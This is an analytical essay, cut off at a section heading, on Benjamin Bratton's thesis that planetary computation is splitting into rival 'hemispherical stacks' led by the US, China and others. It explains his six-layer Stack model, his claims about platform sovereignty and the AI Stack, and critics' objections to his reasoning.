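# Benjamin Bratton's thesis of hemispherical stacks: the division of planetary computation between the United States, China and other powers

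## The Stack: Bratton's six-layer model of computation and sovereignty

Benjamin Bratton is a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, and the director of Antikythera, a research programme of the Berggruen Institute. He argues that the worldwide system of chips, cables, data centres and software is dividing into several rival systems, which he calls hemispherical stacks, each within the sphere of a great power or bloc.

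That claim presupposes a model of the whole that is dividing. Bratton calls this whole planetary computation, and he means "planetary" fairly literally. In an essay for Antikythera that Long Now also published, he imagines a film of the Earth's entire history in which the planet grows an outer crust of satellites, cities and networks in the last few seconds. He models this crust as The Stack, which he set out in a 2014 essay and then in a book of about 500 pages. Its six layers are Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User.

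### What engineers mean by a stack

In computing, a stack is a set of technologies arranged in layers. Each layer does one job and exchanges data only with the layers directly above and below it, under fixed rules called protocols. In *The Black Stack*, Bratton (2014) gives the obvious examples of OSI, a reference model with seven layers, and TCP/IP, the family of protocols the internet runs on. When someone opens a web page, the browser writes a request, a lower layer cuts it into packets, the next puts a numeric address on each packet, and the lowest sends the packets out as electrical pulses, light or radio waves. The receiving machine reverses these steps.

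Engineers like this arrangement because they can change one layer without changing the others. In *Presentation of The Stack*, a lecture at the Los Angeles architecture school SCI-Arc, Bratton (2016) gave the example of the physical link, which can be copper wire, fibre-optic cable or a wireless connection, as long as it works with the adjacent layers. McKenzie Wark, reviewing the book for Public Seminar (2016), connects this modular design with TCP/IP's ability to accommodate developments that no one had planned.

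### The six layers

Bratton applies the scheme to the whole planet. The table lists his layers from the top down, in the order a request passes through them. The definitions follow the book, which Sturlaugson (2016) quotes layer by layer in a review titled *The Stack*.

| Layer | What it contains | Present-day example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Any agent, human or not, that starts an exchange with the system | An AI agent that books a flight |
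| Interface | The images, words and devices through which a User acts on the system | The icons on a phone's screen |
| Address | The names and numbers that single out each thing so that others can reach it | An IP address |
| City | The cities and networks, physical and virtual, in which people live and move | QR codes at a station gate |
| Cloud | Data centres, databases, cables, wireless links and the software that runs across them | Google's data centres and online services |
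| Earth | The minerals, metals and energy that computation consumes | Electricity for AI data centres |

Of the six layers, the User layer differs most from the ordinary meaning of its name. In *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation's Next Phase*, an article drawn from the book's 2026 edition, Bratton describes a User as anything that can use an Interface to send and receive purposeful signals, including algorithms, robots and a tree with a sensor on it. By this definition, a passenger in a driverless car is inside another User.

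The Address layer can also cover more than physical objects. The older internet standard, IPv4, allows about four billion addresses, and its successor, IPv6, uses addresses 128 bits long. Bratton put the new supply at roughly 10²³ addresses per person, but this is too low, since 2¹²⁸ addresses divided among eight billion people is more than 10²⁸ each. Either figure is enough to label every object a person will ever touch. But one could also label the relations between objects, such as a particular bottle of water standing in front of a particular speaker, and then the relations between those relations, until even this supply ran out. Somebody has to choose what receives an address, and that choice determines much of what the system can record or act on.

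A question to an AI chatbot passes through all six layers. Suppose a student in Nairobi asks one to explain a tax form. She is the User, and the chat window is the Interface, which turns her typing into a request and offers her only the actions its designers built in. At the Address layer, her phone looks up the number behind the chatbot's domain name, and the request carries a return address and a code for her account. The request leaves the phone through the City layer, which includes a mast on a nearby roof and a cable under the street. In the Cloud it reaches a data centre, perhaps on another continent, where a language model computes the answer piece by piece on specialised chips. The chips depend on the Earth layer for electricity, cooling water and metals mined years before. The answer travels back up through the layers, and she reads it a few seconds later.

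Bratton calls such a round trip a column, and Sturlaugson explains that every column begins and ends with the User. The student's single question may fall under the authority of the company that runs the chatbot, the state where she lives, and the state that hosts the data centre. Bratton's political argument starts from overlaps like these.

The analogy with engineering is loose. No published protocol governs how the City layer passes data to the Cloud, and the Earth layer supplies power and materials rather than messages. Bogost (2017), in *Ian Bogost reviews The Stack*, asked whether the layers are natural or analytical, "or even rhetorical". Bratton has never claimed that they are a technical standard. In 2014 he wrote that The Stack "both does and does not exist as such", and he now calls the model more a heuristic framework than a map. It is best read as a way of sorting things that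 people usually discuss separately.

Bratton's model does keep one property of engineered stacks, in that the contents of a layer can change while the other layers go on working. He admits, though, that replacing one kind of User with another is harder than replacing copper with fibre. He now expects technologies suited to AI to replace the contents of every layer, and he calls the result the AI Stack.

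### An accidental megastructure

Bratton calls The Stack an *accidental* megastructure. Architects in the 1960s used "megastructure" for a single giant frame, planned by a designer, that could hold a whole city, but nobody designed The Stack as a whole. Mining firms, power companies, standards bodies, search engines and phone makers each built their part for their own reasons, yet the parts work together. Bratton proposes viewing power grids, cloud services, smart-city software and robots as pieces of one vast but incomplete structure rather than as separate kinds of machine.

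The book discusses several attempts to plan something comparable from the start. Wark's review in Public Seminar notes that these include the Soviet internet and Cybersyn, Stafford Beer's system for managing the Chilean economy. The attempts failed or ended early. The network that spread across the planet instead had protocols that left its later uses open.

"Accident" has a second sense in the book. The French theorist Paul Virilio held that whoever invents a technology also invents a new kind of accident. Bratton adds the converse, that accidents produce new technologies. Sturlaugson found this suggestive but unfinished. He asked what theory of accidents would explain the collisions between such wholes if several exist side by side. The question is more pressing now that Bratton writes about several stacks at once.

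### Territory and the functions of the state

The first of the book's two political claims is about territory. In the textbook version, the Westphalian order, named after the 1648 treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War, divides land into bounded areas, each with its own sovereign. Bratton pictures these areas as loops on a flat surface, each containing a king, a currency, a flag and a World Cup team. He concedes that the order never fully held. He argues that computation lays a second order on top of this one rather than drawing more loops.

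Bratton borrows a term for this from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, though he calls Schmitt's history of the subject flawed. Schmitt used the Greek word *nomos* for the basic division of the earth, primarily of land, on which a political order rests. Bratton's "nomos of the Cloud" would assign jurisdiction by layer as well as by territory, so a state and a platform would both have a claim on the same site, person and data. SCI-Arc's summary of his lecture, published with *Presentation of The Stack*, calls this a "delamination of jurisdiction from geography", meaning that authority over a thing becomes separated from its location.

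Bratton goes further and says that computation creates new territory, chiefly the Cloud. One of his examples is Google's patent filings for data centres on towers in international waters, powered by the tides and cooled by the sea. These would have put part of the Cloud outside every state, but the patents were only plans. He also recounts how Google's map shifted the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and how Nicaraguan troops occupied the strip until, after a few phone calls, "cooler heads prevailed". The dispute in fact lasted longer. The map had given Nicaragua an argument, but the International Court of Justice, an institution of the older state system, settled the matter in 2015 by finding that the land belonged to Costa Rica.

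Bratton's second claim is that platforms now perform some of the functions of states. He treats the platform as a third form of organisation beside the state and the market. It centralises as a state does, because all participants must follow its protocols, and decentralises as a market does, because they decide what to use it for. He writes that early states drew their authority from a regular supply of food. Modern states added infrastructure, legal identity, maps and credible currencies, and Cloud platforms now provide versions of all of these. His example for identity is a Google account, which has no formal standing as a replacement for the state's papers but which people find more useful from day to day. Nobody is obliged to join, and members give their attention and compliance in return for the service, so Bratton calls the social contracts of platforms "more extractive than constitutional".

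Meanwhile, states become more like platforms. One example from the 2016 lecture is Estonia, which offers "e-residency" to people who want to work for Estonian companies without living in the country. This makes residency, a legal status once tied to a place, more like an account.

In 2014 Bratton would not say how the exchange would end. He doubted both the then common forecast that states would shrink to "a well-armed health insurance scheme" and the opposite view, popular after the disclosures about American surveillance, that the Cloud is simply the state. By 2026 he is more confident, arguing that platforms have become actors on the scale of states, that states too have become "cloud-based", and that his claim is "far less speculative" than when he first made it. The claim is still about displacement, and states continue to control their borders. A Google account will not get its holder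 through passport control, and a state can order a platform to hand over data or leave the country.

### Google and China

The book's early example of two systems colliding is the conflict between Google and China. In Bratton's account, China hacked Google, and Google pulled out of China. He places these events in a series of conflicts from 2008 onwards, in which the US National Security Agency also hacked both China and Google. The book calls the episode the "First Sino-Google War of 2009". Carswell (2019), in *Monoliths and Dimensions*, counts the phrase among the book's deliberate exaggerations and reads the whole work as theory-fiction, a genre that mixes theory with storytelling.

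In the passage that Carswell quotes, Bratton describes a disagreement over what the internet is, a conflict less between two superpowers than "between two logics of terminal control". Under the first, the internet is an extension of the state, or at least subordinate to it. Under the second, it is a privately controlled civil society that crosses borders and can claim rights and even take over state functions. Bratton illustrates the Chinese position with a saying of Fang Binxing, one of the chief architects of the Great Firewall, which filters foreign internet traffic in China. Fang said that water has no nationality, but riverbeds are sovereign territory, and a country may keep polluted water out.

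Google put its position into practice by supporting uProxy, a browser add-on that let a person behind a firewall send traffic through the connection of someone in another country. Bratton wrote that, for the purposes of internet geography, a user in Beijing with such a link would be "both in and not in China". The two geometries apply to the same person at once, and neither overrides the other.

This conflict is between a state, China, and a company, Google. Bratton insisted in 2014 that more was at stake than a standoff between the proxies of two states. That claim requires Google to represent something other than the United States, so it differs considerably from the idea of a US stack confronting a China stack. In the 2026 article, Google has a home power, because Bratton describes global platforms as enclosed within the expanded borders of their "host hemisphere". He cites app bans, service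 withdrawals and closer ties to governments.

### From essay to anniversary edition

Bratton wrote most of the book between 2011 and 2014, when Google's departure from China was still recent. "The Black Stack", published in *e-flux journal* in March 2014, already names the six layers but examines only the Cloud and the User at length. The title refers to whatever Stack will succeed the present one. In *Machine Vision*, an interview with DIS Magazine, Bratton said that people know this successor is coming and will help to make it, but cannot recognise it in advance.

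He presented the model again in October 2014 in a lecture, *The Stack*, at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Sources date the book, *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty*, to either 2015 or 2016. The library record for *The stack* (2015) gives the imprint year, while Penguin Random House lists the hardcover of *The Stack* (2016) as released on 19 February 2016.

Reviewers admired the book's scope but disagreed about its prose. Bogost found a "compelling case for computing as a global leviathan", but he had to extract it from what he estimated were more than 200,000 words, and he feared that the book would become "a tome to own and display, rather than a tool to use". Sturlaugson found the writing delightful and the structure clear, but complained of a missing bibliography and broken links. Bratton's description of the book as a design brief, a document from which designers could work,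 persuaded few reviewers. Sturlaugson could not tell whether it was for designers interested in geopolitics or geographers looking for design ideas, and he thought it had too little empirical data to serve as a robust brief. Scannell, in boundary 2 online, also wondered what or whom the brief was for.

MIT Press published the tenth-anniversary edition of *The Stack* on 3 February 2026, with a new preface by Bratton. Two days later, The MIT Press Reader ran an article he adapted from it. He writes that since the first edition, AI has begun to replace what the layers contain and The Stack has multiplied into several stacks.

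## What a hemispherical stack is, and how many there are

A hemispherical stack is a layered computing system that one great power steers and that extends beyond that power's borders into its sphere of influence. Its layers run from mines and power stations up to its Users. This definition combines descriptions that Bratton has given since 2018. In a Berlin lecture that year, *An Update on The Stack*, he said that The Stack was dividing, much as a cell does, into "hemispherical stacks, not national stacks". He added that states steer the new systems even where Westphalian borders do not contain them. The lecture was part of Datatopia, which ran from 30 August to 2 September according to e-flux's *projekt bauhaus Werkstatt / Datatopia* (2018).

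### Spheres of influence

"Hemispherical" is misleading, because a globe has only two halves and Bratton has never limited the stacks to two. He uses "hemisphere" roughly as diplomats do, to mean a region where a great power expects to set the terms. He had used the word before the lecture: Spike Art Magazine's *Alphavilles and Hemispherical Rotations* (2017) announced his talk of the same title, and in *On Anthropolysis* he wrote of "hemispherical grossraum".

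*Grossraum*, or "great space", is another term from Carl Schmitt, whose *nomos* Bratton had borrowed for the book. It means a region of several states in which one power predominates and from which it excludes outsiders. Schmitt developed the idea in Nazi Germany in 1939, modelling it on the Monroe Doctrine of 1823. In that doctrine, the United States told European powers to stay out of the Western Hemisphere, most of which it did not own or govern. Schmitt used the idea to justify German domination of Europe. Bratton adopts the regional structure without that justification.

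A stack's territory need not be in one piece. In the Berlin lecture Bratton put Australia, New Zealand and Israel in the same stack as Europe and North America. He thought nationalism and shared language explained less of this grouping than one might suppose. He also distinguished his stacks from a "patchwork" of small private states, an idea popular with some libertarians. He thought a patchwork would only produce more Westphalian zones.

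China fits the idea of a hemispherical stack less easily, because its firewall closely follows the national border and in that respect its stack looks national. Bratton found its wider reach in logistics, above all in the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of ports, roads and railways across Asia, Africa and Europe. He called the programme both real and not real. Some of the ports and roads exist, but the single system they are supposed to form is largely a story, which attracts investment to build more of them.

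### How the list changed

The thesis takes its name from Bratton's essay "On Hemispherical Stacks", which appeared four years after the lecture, in October 2022, in Digital Earth's *Vertical Atlas*, a book on the geopolitics of digital technology. The essay is about connection as well as division. In a passage he later quoted in the essay that Long Now published, Bratton warns against treating the planetary and the plural as opposites. Societies may look back on separate pasts, he wrote, but "we will inhabit conjoined futures".

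Antikythera began work in October 2022, with Hemispherical Stacks as one of its five research areas. In *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, an interview with Nils Gilman for the magazine Noema, Bratton described a "segmentation into enclosed quasi-sovereign domains" and called every layer of The Stack a new battlefield. He mentioned chip manufacturing, blocked apps and proposals for new systems of internet addresses, but did not say which powers owned the quasi-sovereign domains.

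Bratton has since been more willing to name the stacks. He, Chen and Likavčan list them in their introduction to a collection of speculative writing, also called *Hemispherical Stacks*, that Antikythera released in November 2025. The article adapted from the anniversary edition of the book contains another list.

| Date | Text | Stacks named |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *An Update on The Stack* | Chinese, Euro-American and Russian, with others in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Japan |
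| 2025 | Essay published by Long Now | "North Atlantic-Pacific" and Chinese, while India, the Gulf, Russia and Europe follow their own courses |
| November 2025 | Introduction by Bratton and colleagues | US, China, India, Gulf and "perhaps a Eurostack" |
| February 2026 | Article by Bratton | China, US, India, EU, "and so forth" |

Europe's position has changed the most. In 2018 it was still inside the Euro-American stack, although Bratton thought its data-protection law, the GDPR, might turn the EU into "a kind of Galapagos jurisdiction", evolving in isolation. He allowed that American regulators might copy the law instead. By 2025 Europe was on its own course. Bratton had dropped his November "perhaps" by February, but a stack takes longer than three months to build, so the difference is probably one of emphasis.

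Russia was among the three clearest cases in 2018, with its own search engine, Yandex, and its own social network, VK, but it is missing from both of the latest lists. Neither text explains why. Even in 2018, Bratton described Russia as trying to build a firewall after the fact, without much success. When Moscow tried to block the messaging service Telegram that year, Telegram moved between Google's and Amazon's servers. The authorities blocked those servers too and cut off access to Google Docs, which much of the country used for work. Bratton says people taught their grandmothers to install VPNs, which route traffic around such blocks, and VPN use quadrupled in about two weeks. The episode suggests that a state can enclose little when foreign companies run its Cloud layer.

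The basis of the division has also shifted. The 2018 lecture defined each stack mainly by data, as the domain that a power can sense and model, and labelled two of them GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) and BAT (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent). The 2025 texts devote far more space to chips, minerals and energy. But Antikythera, which lists Hemispherical Stacks as ongoing work in 2026, still describes data, and above all the right to model it, as a "sovereign substance".

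### Two stacks or several

Bratton's own reading of hemispherical stacks is multipolar. Many readers instead take his thesis as a prediction of a new cold war, in which only the American and Chinese stacks count and everyone else eventually joins one of them. Bratton rejected this bipolar reading from the start. He told the Berlin audience that imagining a "stack-level Cold War" had almost become a convention, and that things were "really not at all that simple".

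His 2025 wording still allows for the other one. In the Long Now essay, only the American-based and Chinese stacks are "delinking", while India, the Gulf, Russia and Europe have "charted courses based on citizenship identification, protection and information filtering". Identification presumably refers to India, whose national system of digital identity and payments is called India Stack, and protection to Europe. These are rules and services that a government can add to hardware and clouds supplied by others.

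The number of stacks depends on how much of a stack a power must have to count. Bratton's own definition is demanding, since the same essay describes "sovereign computational systems" that extend from energy and minerals through cloud platforms to the politics of the User. Europe and India do not have all of these layers. They may still count because they are trying to build the missing ones, or because controlling a few is enough. Bratton has not said which, but he and his colleagues call the process incomplete, which favours the first explanation.

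AI strengthens the case for a bipolar division. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) applies a standard index of concentration to the countries whose organisations make frontier models, the most advanced ones. The index adds up the squares of percentage shares, so it would be 10,000 if one country had the whole field and 5,000 if two had half each. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, so frontier model-making is already at least as concentrated as it would be if two countries split it evenly. The index does not show whether the same is true of payment systems, identity schemes or data law, where the other powers have done most of their building.

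### Splinternet, decoupling and digital sovereignty

The more familiar term "splinternet" partly overlaps with "hemispherical stacks". It refers to the division of the internet's content and protocols, so that people in different countries see different sites or use incompatible networks. In *Governing the Megastructure*, an interview with FARSIGHT, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, Bratton said he prefers "multipolar computation". He regards regional division as a feature of planetary computation, and a stack includes mines, chip factories and power supplies as well as websites.

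Economic decoupling is the reduction of trade, investment and supply ties between two economies. It can affect furniture or soya beans without affecting computation, and one layer of the stack can decouple while another opens up. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how China's openly released models developed while the United States tightened its controls on chip exports.

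Digital sovereignty is a state's aim of controlling the data, networks and software within its own borders. Bratton observes in his Long Now essay that democracies and authoritarians love the idea equally. A hemispherical stack, by contrast, extends one power's control into other countries, and a small state may want digital sovereignty in order to keep out of another power's stack.

### Which stack is the student in?

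The student in Nairobi who asked a chatbot about her tax form makes a good test case if the technology she uses comes from several countries. Suppose the mast on the nearby roof is Chinese-made and belongs to a Kenyan operator, and her phone runs an American operating system. The chatbot uses a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters an American cloud company has downloaded and runs in its data centre in South Africa.

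By ownership, she is mostly in the US stack, since American companies own the operating system and the cloud. The Chinese developer may hold rights in the model, but it neither runs this copy nor sees her question. By location, she is in none of the listed stacks, because she, the mast and the data centre are all in Africa, which has no stack in the recent lists. By law, she falls under both Kenya and the United States, because Kenya's data-protection act covers her and the CLOUD Act, an American statute of 2018, allows US authorities to demand data that American providers hold abroad. By use, she is in the Chinese stack, if in any, because the model she consults was trained in a Chinese laboratory.

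Supply concerns who could cut her off, and how quickly. The US government could order the cloud company to stop serving Kenya, and the chatbot would stop working that day. If the Chinese government stopped the sale of spare parts and software updates for the mast, the network would deteriorate over months or years. Nobody can withdraw the model already released, although its developer could choose not to release the next version.

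Bratton has not set out a test for such cases. His statements about data suggest that she belongs to the US stack, because the American cloud company can record and model what she does. Supply seems the better criterion, since the thesis concerns delinking, and a dependence matters most when someone threatens to end it. By that criterion she is also mainly in the US stack today, though she depends on China too, and losing Chinese supply would affect her more slowly. An open-weight model ties her to its country of origin much less than a cloud service does.

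Part of the difficulty disappears if the question is about the exchange rather than the person. In the discussion after his Berlin lecture, Bratton said that a User is a position rather than an identity, and that anyone enters and leaves many positions in a day. An hour later the student may pay for lunch through a Kenyan mobile-money service and watch videos on a Chinese app, which changes the column of layers she is using but not the hemisphere she is in.

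The case counts against the strict idea of a great space, because Schmitt's version excludes rival powers and here both are involved in the same phone call. Such a mixture is plausible. The workshops behind *Vertical Atlas* devoted a 2019 event to Africa as the scene of "fierce competition" between Chinese and American cloud platforms and hardware giants. The term "hemispherical stack" describes countries that build these systems better than it describes countries that buy from several of those countries at once.

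### The AI Stack

Bratton thinks a second change, the shift to AI, may overtake this division before it is finished. Investors used to say that software was eating the world, and Bratton and colleagues write that AI is now "eating software". The present layers developed around procedural software, in which a machine follows steps written by a programmer. A system built for AI has to train models on enormous quantities of data and then run them for users. Bratton expects a "comprehensive" replacement of the old layers.

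At the Earth layer, Bratton says, platforms are already securing as much electricity as they can, which may finally make new kinds of nuclear reactor profitable. At the Address layer, he expects people to start producing data about the world specifically to train models, which until now have mostly been trained on existing data. He says AI agents blur the Interface and User layers, because people act through agents and agents also act themselves. In the Long Now essay, he describes the old Stack as a largely state-funded accident and expects its successor to be several overlapping systems, privately funded and deliberately designed.

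If he is right, today's lists rank the powers by the wrong assets. The national search engines, app stores and filters that a country spent twenty years building could matter little, while a country with spare electricity but few platforms of its own, such as a Gulf state, could move up the rankings. It is less clear whether AI would deepen or reduce the division between stacks. Bratton notes that states already treat AI as a primary domain of security, which would bind companies more closely to their home powers. He also suggests that AI shows how private enterprises might operate more independently.

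"Comprehensive" is still a forecast. The Long Now essay anticipates a move to neuromorphic systems, whose circuits imitate neurons, but the leading models run on digital chips and reach people through ordinary phones, browsers and internet protocols. So far AI has mostly been added to the old layers, and it uses a great deal of resources.

### Scenario fictions

Antikythera studies the thesis partly through fiction. Bratton told Noema in 2022 that the programme was working with science-fiction writers on scenarios. That work produced the collection of November 2025, edited by Bratton, the Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan and the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan. e-flux's *Antikythera Journal* (2025) lists eighteen contributors, including Gilman and the Japanese novelist Taiyo Fujii.

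The editors wanted "scenario fiction" to be an alternative to both scenario planning and science fiction. Think tanks invented scenario planning, but Bratton and colleagues complain that they now use it mainly to protect established institutions. Science fiction is bolder but needs heroes and plots, and lately it has favoured dystopias. A scenario fiction has no protagonist. It starts with a change in technology and follows the effects through institutions, economies and ecologies over decades.

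In the introduction's example, a conventional story might follow a lone hacker through a Shenzhen ravaged by climate change. The scenario fiction would leave the hacker out and describe how supply chains move back to the Pearl River Delta, the manufacturing region around the city, while another currency becomes dominant worldwide and informal bodies start running neighbourhoods. The reader would have to imagine the people who live there.

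Bratton had described something similar in the 2018 lecture, where he imagined states with almost no people. Such a state might be a string of robotic ports along the Arctic coast. Its rulers would pay an army to guard the industrial wealth and be spared "the nuisance of a larger society".

Neither piece is a forecast, which would commit to an outcome, preferably with a date and a probability, so that others could check it. The editors call their scenarios "provocations, not prescriptions" and ask readers to treat them as parts of a mosaic, in which two scenarios may contradict each other without either being wrong. Bratton says his ideal project leaves its makers unsure whether it would be the best or the worst thing in the world if it came true. He also thinks some models are most useful when they fail, as when a climate projection frightens people into cutting emissions and so prevents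 the warming it projected.

The contributors were writing for a collection that starts from the division into stacks, so their scenarios can show what such a world might be like, but they are not evidence that it is coming.

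## Why Bratton holds that geopolitics and computation divide together

Bratton's case for the division into stacks is that states now govern largely by computing, and that computation therefore divides when world power does. He has never set the argument out step by step, so the numbered version here is a reconstruction from his Long Now essay, his FARSIGHT interview, his 2025 introduction with Chen and Likavčan, and his 2026 article.

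1. To govern a society is to sense it, model it and act back on it. Politics, the contest over the symbols of power, is something else.
2. Computing systems now do much of this work.
3. The ability to build a stack therefore becomes a condition of sovereignty.
4. Rival powers therefore enclose the layers they can control.

The conclusion is that the division of world power and the division of computation are "the same thing".

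Premise 4 does not follow from the first three alone, because a power that needed a stack could buy one from a seller it trusted. Bratton adds rivalry to explain why need leads to enclosure. He told FARSIGHT that competition over minerals, energy, chips and data becomes inevitable once the capacity to produce a society depends on them. The first three premises are more conceptual and can be tested by argument, but only the record of what governments and companies have done can show whether the enclosure is happening.

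### Governance and politics

In the Long Now essay, Bratton describes governance as the way any complex system, including a society, can "sense, model and recursively act back upon itself". "Recursively" means that the result of each action feeds into the next round of sensing. In an epidemic, a health ministry collects test results, estimates how the infection will spread and closes schools. The closures change the following week's results, and the ministry adjusts. The election that put the minister in office is part of politics, and Bratton has a low opinion of politics in this sense. In *On Anthropolysis*, Bratton wrote that people who face ecological threats will vote for sovereigns who claim to "make reality obey the tribal narrative".

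The definition leaves out the purpose of governing. The ministry's model can estimate how many infections a closure prevents and how many lessons pupils lose, but it cannot determine how many lost lessons preventing an infection is worth. The sociologist R. Joshua Scannell raised a similar complaint in *Architectures of Managerial Triumphalism*. He and McKenzie Wark both reviewed the 2015 book, not the later thesis, so their criticisms apply to hemispherical stacks only where the thesis relies on the same ideas, as it does here. Bratton had suggested in the book that the limits of a computational model may help to decide what is governable. Scannell wanted to know "who and what is going to get killed" if things go one way and not another, and he found that Bratton stopped just when the analysis might have answered this. The "managerial triumphalism" of his title is confidence that engineers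 and institutions will fix the faults.

Bratton has answered a related charge, that he holds a techno-authoritarian view of society as merely a system to manage. When the FARSIGHT interviewer raised it in connection with *The Revenge of the Real*, Bratton's 2021 book on the pandemic, he replied that some people hear him asking for more surveillance of individuals when he means following a virus as it moves across many bodies. His reply addresses a worry about privacy but not Scannell's question of who decides.

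Bratton's own distinction between governance and politics offers a better reply. In the 2026 article, Bratton writes that technical systems absorb "functional governance (if not necessarily 'politics')", at the expense of legal and legislative institutions. Premise 1 can stand as a definition on these terms. But sovereignty includes the final decision as well as the sensing and modelling, so a claim about governance is not automatically a claim about sovereignty.

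### Law, armies and taxes

Climate policy is probably Bratton's best example for premise 2. Governments respond to projections that come from satellites, sensors and supercomputers, and no ministry could do the sensing or modelling by hand. Scannell gives a less welcome example, the body cameras that American police wear. Axon, formerly Taser, controls the servers behind them. In Scannell's account, the state still authorises the officer's violence, but the system that frames the situation for the officer is "private, and inhuman".

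Bratton claims more than premise 2 requires. In the Long Now essay he rejects the idea that political institutions supervise computation from outside, and says that planetary computation is itself governance. He told FARSIGHT that the EU's attempt to control AI by law was like Napoleon passing a law against electricity. The comparison gives this view little support, because although no government managed to abolish electricity, governments did license it, set its price and in many countries own the grid.

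On an older account, a state's power rests on law, armies and taxation. A computer can work out what a company owes, but the company pays because courts and bailiffs can enforce the bill. Scannell makes a similar objection to Bratton's book, which describes The Stack as "the machine as the state". He accepts that some machines exert sovereign power and that many officials work for machines, but he doubts that any machines are states.

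Scannell also describes a meeting he attended a few days after the 2016 election with mid-level executives from a very large, unnamed technology company. They assumed that their company would help to protect Americans from the incoming government. A month later, most of the industry's largest firms attended Donald Trump's technology roundtable, and the company gave half a million dollars towards his inauguration. For Scannell, the meeting showed how easily the boundary between software and sovereignty blurs. The firms' later actions suggest they knew that the government controlled the courts and the army.

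Bratton and colleagues reply that states are not withering away. They write that states have always gathered information and always evolve towards new ways of sensing and modelling a society. This is a good but limited answer. A tax office needs a record of incomes before it can bill anyone, and an army has to find its target. Scannell himself describes how American drone strikes depended on surveillance and data analysis. But if the reply is right, computation makes law, armies and taxes more effective without replacing them. Computing systems do much of the work of governing (premise 2), but the claim that they *are* governance is too strong.

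### States without a stack

Bratton writes in the Long Now essay, "If society runs on computation, the ability to make computational hardware is the ability ..." The 2026 article has a shorter version: "To build a Stack is to build a society and vice versa."

Most states govern without a stack of their own, which makes them counterexamples to the claim that sovereignty requires one. Denmark uses a great deal of foreign hardware and software to tax, police and educate its people, and few would call it less than sovereign. Bratton even holds it up as a model. In 2017 the Danish government appointed a Tech Ambassador with a mandate across foreign and security policy, and Bratton told FARSIGHT that it was wise to treat relations with Google as seriously as relations with a state. This advice suits a country that deals with the owners of a stack rather than building its own.

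Denmark governs at its suppliers' discretion. Bratton says in the same interview that while states were bringing the online world under their control, their capacity to govern came to depend much more on systems they don't directly control. Some governments have concluded that they should build their own systems. *A Diverse World Of Sovereign AI Zones*, an essay by Nathan Gardels in Noema, the magazine he edits, reports on an article by Dang Nguyen about Vietnam. Nguyen writes that Vietnam refuses both American and Chinese models and is making its own language models, cloud infrastructure and training data. She describes the choice as one between renting a mind and training one. Her list does not include chips, however, so even Vietnam's "third stack" may run on foreign chips.

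This answer supports the premise that a state needs secure access to a stack, which is weaker than Bratton's premise. Building its own stack is the most expensive way for a state to get that access. It can also use several suppliers, rely on an ally or keep its own copy of an open-weight model.

Part of the problem is that Bratton uses "computation" in two senses. In the Long Now essay he counts Sumerian clay tablets, which recorded transactions, as an early artefact of computation. In that broad sense every state has needed computation, so premise 3 is true but irrelevant to chip factories. In the narrow sense of chips, clouds and networks, the premise is relevant to today's rivalries, but Denmark is an exception to it.

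Wark's largely sympathetic review for Public Seminar suggests a further doubt about whose sovereignty a stack serves. Wark thinks the big cloud companies, though varied, follow the desires of a "vectorialist class", which rules by controlling information rather than land or factories. These companies collect more value from their users' data than they spend on serving those users. A company with this aim may not put its stack at its home government's disposal. Bratton's best reply is his later claim that platforms have been drawing closer to their home states.

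### Technological determinism

A technological determinist believes that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt. Bratton invites the label when he writes that computation is reforming geopolitical regimes "in its image". In a passage of the book that Wark quotes, he also suggests that much of what people call neoliberalism is a product of computing, which reverses the usual explanation of computing as a product of capitalism. Wark, writing in Public Seminar, welcomed this as close to an old Marxist method that starts from the forces of production, roughly the tools, machines and skills of a period. Wark also noticed that Bratton, who regards The Stack as an accident, resists any reading in which history heads for a fixed end.

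In the Long Now essay, Bratton responds partly with a countercharge, accusing political theorists of explaining technology entirely by society and humanities scholars of explaining it entirely by culture. He says politics and governance always exist in a technical milieu that "both causes and limits their development". In the 2022 Noema interview, he also denied that computation had to turn out as it has, complaining that "we turned it into a giant slot machine" and saying that the stack we have is not the one we want or need.

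He is therefore not a determinist about what people do with computation. He is closer to determinism about its form, because he expects every bloc to arrive at much the same platform structure whatever its traditions. But a strict determinist would have difficulty explaining the stacks at all, because the internet's basic protocols have changed far less since the 1990s than the relations between the states that use them. If the network is now dividing, the cause must lie partly in those relations, as premise 4 implies by referring to *rival* powers.

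### "The same thing"

Bratton concludes that the division of geopolitics and the division of computation are the same thing, though he qualifies this in some texts. In the undated FARSIGHT interview, he says they are "arguably the same thing", and in the Long Now essay, he says they are the same thing "in many respects". He and his colleagues call them "the same phenomenon" in their introduction, and in the 2026 article he writes that "they are the same thing".

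Bratton means that the geopolitical and computational divisions are identical, as water and H₂O are, so neither can occur without the other. This is a stronger claim than correlation, and whenever he makes it in his own texts he says that the two do more than track one another. It is also stronger than mutual causation, in which a diplomatic quarrel might lead a government to ban a foreign app and the ban might then make the quarrel worse.

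World power has been divided without any division of computation, for instance among the European empires of 1900. Bratton could reply that he is only talking about the past decade, but Russia is harder to explain. It was one of the four powers he named when he made the claim to FARSIGHT, and it is missing from his latest lists of stacks. Yet it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Any map of world power has to include Russia, so it would not match Bratton's latest lists of stacks.

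Bratton told FARSIGHT that society does not exist before the infrastructure that mediates it, because the capacity to produce one is the capacity to produce the other. He offered this as a reason for treating the two as identical. At most, it shows that a modern society cannot do without such infrastructure, and a society can depend on something without being identical to it.

The premises support a partial identity between geopolitics and computation. When a government bans a foreign app, the ban is both an act of foreign policy and a change to the stack, and it would be odd to ask which caused the other. A dispute over a river or a fishing ground, however, is connected to computation only by cause and effect, if at all. Events like app bans have probably become more common since 2015, which would make the claim truer now than it was then. The 2026 article would still have been more accurate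 if it had kept the phrase "in many respects".

### Whether the division is cultural

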